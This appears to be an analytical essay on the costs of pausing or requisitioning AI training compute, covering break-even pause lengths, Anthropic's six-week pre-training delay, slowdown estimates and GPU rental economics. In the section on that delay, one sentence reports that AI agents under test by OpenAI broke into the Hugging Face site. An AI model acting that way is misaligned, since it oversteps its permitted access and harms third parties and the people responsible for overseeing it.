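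The rule is also too pessimistic in assuming that the old run can't benefit from anything invented during the pause. The owner can finish an old pre-training run and then apply the newest reinforcement learning methods to it. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a pre-training loss of 0.279, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), but their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5.

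The equal losses suggest that much of the progress carries over to old checkpoints, though they don't prove that the models shared a base, and some of the gain probably came from spending more on reinforcement learning. Only progress that doesn't carry over, such as a new model architecture, should count towards g. If half of a sixfold yearly gain carried over (a factor of √6, or about 2.4), the break-even pauses would double, to 9.3 months for a half-finished run and 31 months for one that is 90% done.

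A war could slow progress too. The relevant g is the rate at which the run's owner improves its own methods, and it falls if the government also takes the machines the owner's researchers use. If research stops completely, g is 1 and the owner should resume the run after a pause of any length. The checkpoint would still fall behind competitors' models, but the owner would have nothing better to replace it with.

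Progress might slow even if small experiments continued. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In a hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in one of 10²⁵. Without large runs, researchers would have trouble telling which of their ideas would help much more at scale.

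Epoch AI made a related argument in *The longest training run* (2022). A developer with a fixed release date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better methods. A run of L years that ends on that date achieves progress proportional to L/gᴸ, which is greatest when L = 1/ln(g). Given how fast hardware and software were improving at the time, Epoch AI concluded that runs longer than 14 to 15 months made no sense. With g = 6 and no improvement in hardware, the same formula gives 6.7 months.

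That limit doesn't apply directly to a paused run, because the chips do other useful work during the pause. If the owner stops a four-month run halfway for four months, the run takes eight months from start to finish. That is longer than Epoch AI's formula allows, but the pause is shorter than the 4.6-month break-even pause, so the owner should still finish the run.

### The run and the research

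A final training run can be surprisingly short. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Radar Digital, the same essay also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. An Anthropic co-founder confirmed that this count includes reinforcement learning, according to the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

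An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% efficiency, 220,000 such chips, as many as Colossus 1 has, perform 8.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. They would complete 10²⁶ operations in

10²⁶ ÷ (8.8 × 10¹⁹) = 1.14 million seconds, or about 13 days.

With two weeks' notice, an owner could finish a run of this size before handing over the site. Abandoning the run would be a modest loss, since the whole run takes about 69 million GPU-hours, or $139 million at $2 per GPU-hour. A 38-day pause would reduce the value of the saved work by about $24 million.

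Some runs are much larger. *My picture of the present in AI* calculates that a three-month frontier run could reach 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. Commenting on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big pre-training run will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. A run of that size would occupy Colossus 1 for six and a half months, and pausing it for 38 days would cost around $350 million by the same reasoning. Anthropic also has a reason to publicise its low figures. 机器之心 notes that the company has been calling since June for laws on frontier models to apply from 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶.

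If most final runs are this small, developers must use most of their machines for something else. Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training. Final runs of released models took a minority of the $5 billion, and the rest went to experiments and unreleased models.

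This estimate covers one company two years ago, and no developer has published an audited breakdown since. But Kaplan's comments are consistent with it. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any single run, but calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

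A government that took a large share of a developer's machines would therefore mostly interrupt experiments. Experiments are harder to value than a single training run, because each one is cheap and many fail. Together they produce the yearly efficiency gain assumed in the break-even rule.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

The nearest real case is Anthropic's voluntary delay in training its next model. On 30 November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, that no security incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would wait longer if necessary.

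OpenAI paused its own model training in July, after agents it was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the pause.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial". A commenter asked whether Anthropic might spend the time on later stages of training for models it had already pre-trained. Amodei's statement doesn't rule that out, and it would make commercial sense, since the machines can stay in use while the next big run is on hold.

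The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will have little effect on long-run progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, but suspects that the model slightly understates the postponement. Amodei and Lifland measure different things. Six weeks is a long time for customers waiting for a new product, but researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the eventual run will benefit.

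OpenAI's recent history may be a larger example of this. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum user argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once, which caused the sudden fall in loss in 2026. The user offers this as the simplest explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it. If it is right, most of the research kept its value while the large runs were stalled.

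The group's estimates are much larger for measures that limit research itself:

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training postponed by six weeks, research continues | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before each new model may help with research | about 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| The same with a 60–90-day wait | about 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
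| Research to improve capabilities limited to 15% of computing | about a year | A runaway acceleration of AI progress |

The first three rows come from Lifland and the last from Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days, but they used the same group's model, so this is weak confirmation. The AI Futures Project also wants a much stronger slowdown than Amodei does, so a low estimate for Anthropic's delay suits its argument, though the difference between the first and last rows is too large to explain that way.

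The last row most resembles a large wartime diversion. Larsen and Dean imagine a developer that uses 64% of its computing for research to improve capabilities and 19% to serve customers. In their example of a slower pace, research falls to 19% and customers get 51%. A government that moved a developer's machines from research to military inference would make a similar shift, but to serve officers and analysts. The main difference is that Larsen and Dean's limit would start in January 2027 and stay in force, while a war might last weeks. They also call their estimate rough.

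In a short war, the loss depends on how much research slows when a developer has less computing. Suppose, for illustration, that research speed grows with the square root of the machines available, because researchers would drop their least promising experiments first. A developer that lost a third of its research computing would then work at 82% of its normal speed and fall about 7 days behind over 38 days. Losing half would put it 11 days behind. If speed instead fell in direct proportion to computing, the losses would be 13 and 19 days. All of these exceed the two to three days lost to Anthropic's delay, even though that delay is slightly longer than the air campaign was.

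How much harm a diversion does depends on which jobs stop. An owner that can choose would pause the final training run and keep the experiments going, so a government would do less harm by asking for a number of chips than by naming a particular cluster or building.

### Hardware, revenue and rivals

Chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them. At $30,000 per GPU, written off evenly over five years, Colossus 1's 220,000 GPUs lose about $3.6 million in value a day. That is a normal business cost while they are working. If the site sat idle for six months while builders prepared it for classified use, its GPUs would lose about $660 million in value.

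The site would also become less important during the pause. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and at that rate a cluster's share of it falls by 38% in six months. However, demand has been strong enough that owners can still find customers for older chips, as SpaceX did for Colossus 1.

Lost revenue would usually exceed the cost of hardware ageing. SpaceX's June prospectus gives a full price of $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, or $5.27 per GPU-hour, while DeepSeek assumed $2. The table shows what a 38-day loan would cost at each rate.

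| Machines borrowed for 38 days | At $2 per GPU-hour | At SpaceX's price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,500 GPUs, the cautious estimate for the Iran war's peak | $4.6 million | $12 million |
| All 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 | $400 million | $1.06 billion |

A developer that serves its own customers would lose more than the rent, because it charges them more than the chips cost and some customers might not come back. A government could fairly easily compensate the developer for lost rent, but the two would find it much harder to agree on a price for lost customers or a delayed model.

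A developer may worry most about losing ground to competitors. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A month's interruption at one company could therefore change the ranking of the American companies. If the government spread the burden evenly among them, their ranking would stay the same, but they would all lose part of their lead over China.

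With demand as low as it was in 2026, this is avoidable. The 2,500 GPUs in the cautious estimate are about 0.15% of the computing that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI. A government that needed far more could also look beyond frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own around a third of the world's AI computing, and guesses that their frontier laboratories use only about half of it. Much of the rest runs cloud customers' work and recommendation systems. Displacing that work would annoy customers and advertisers but hardly affect the development of new models.

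The Pentagon also has an interest in letting training continue. In a June 2026 court declaration, it called xAI's (now SpaceXAI's) training capacity at Colossus 2 important to its mission. A court declaration supports one side's case, so it isn't a neutral assessment, but the department does use xAI's models and benefits when they improve. At 40% efficiency, Colossus 2's 1.475 million H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two days, and one of 1.5 × 10²⁷ in about a month. In a war of 90 to 180 days, a new model trained there could be ready before the fighting ended, and it might be worth more to the military than the extra inference capacity.
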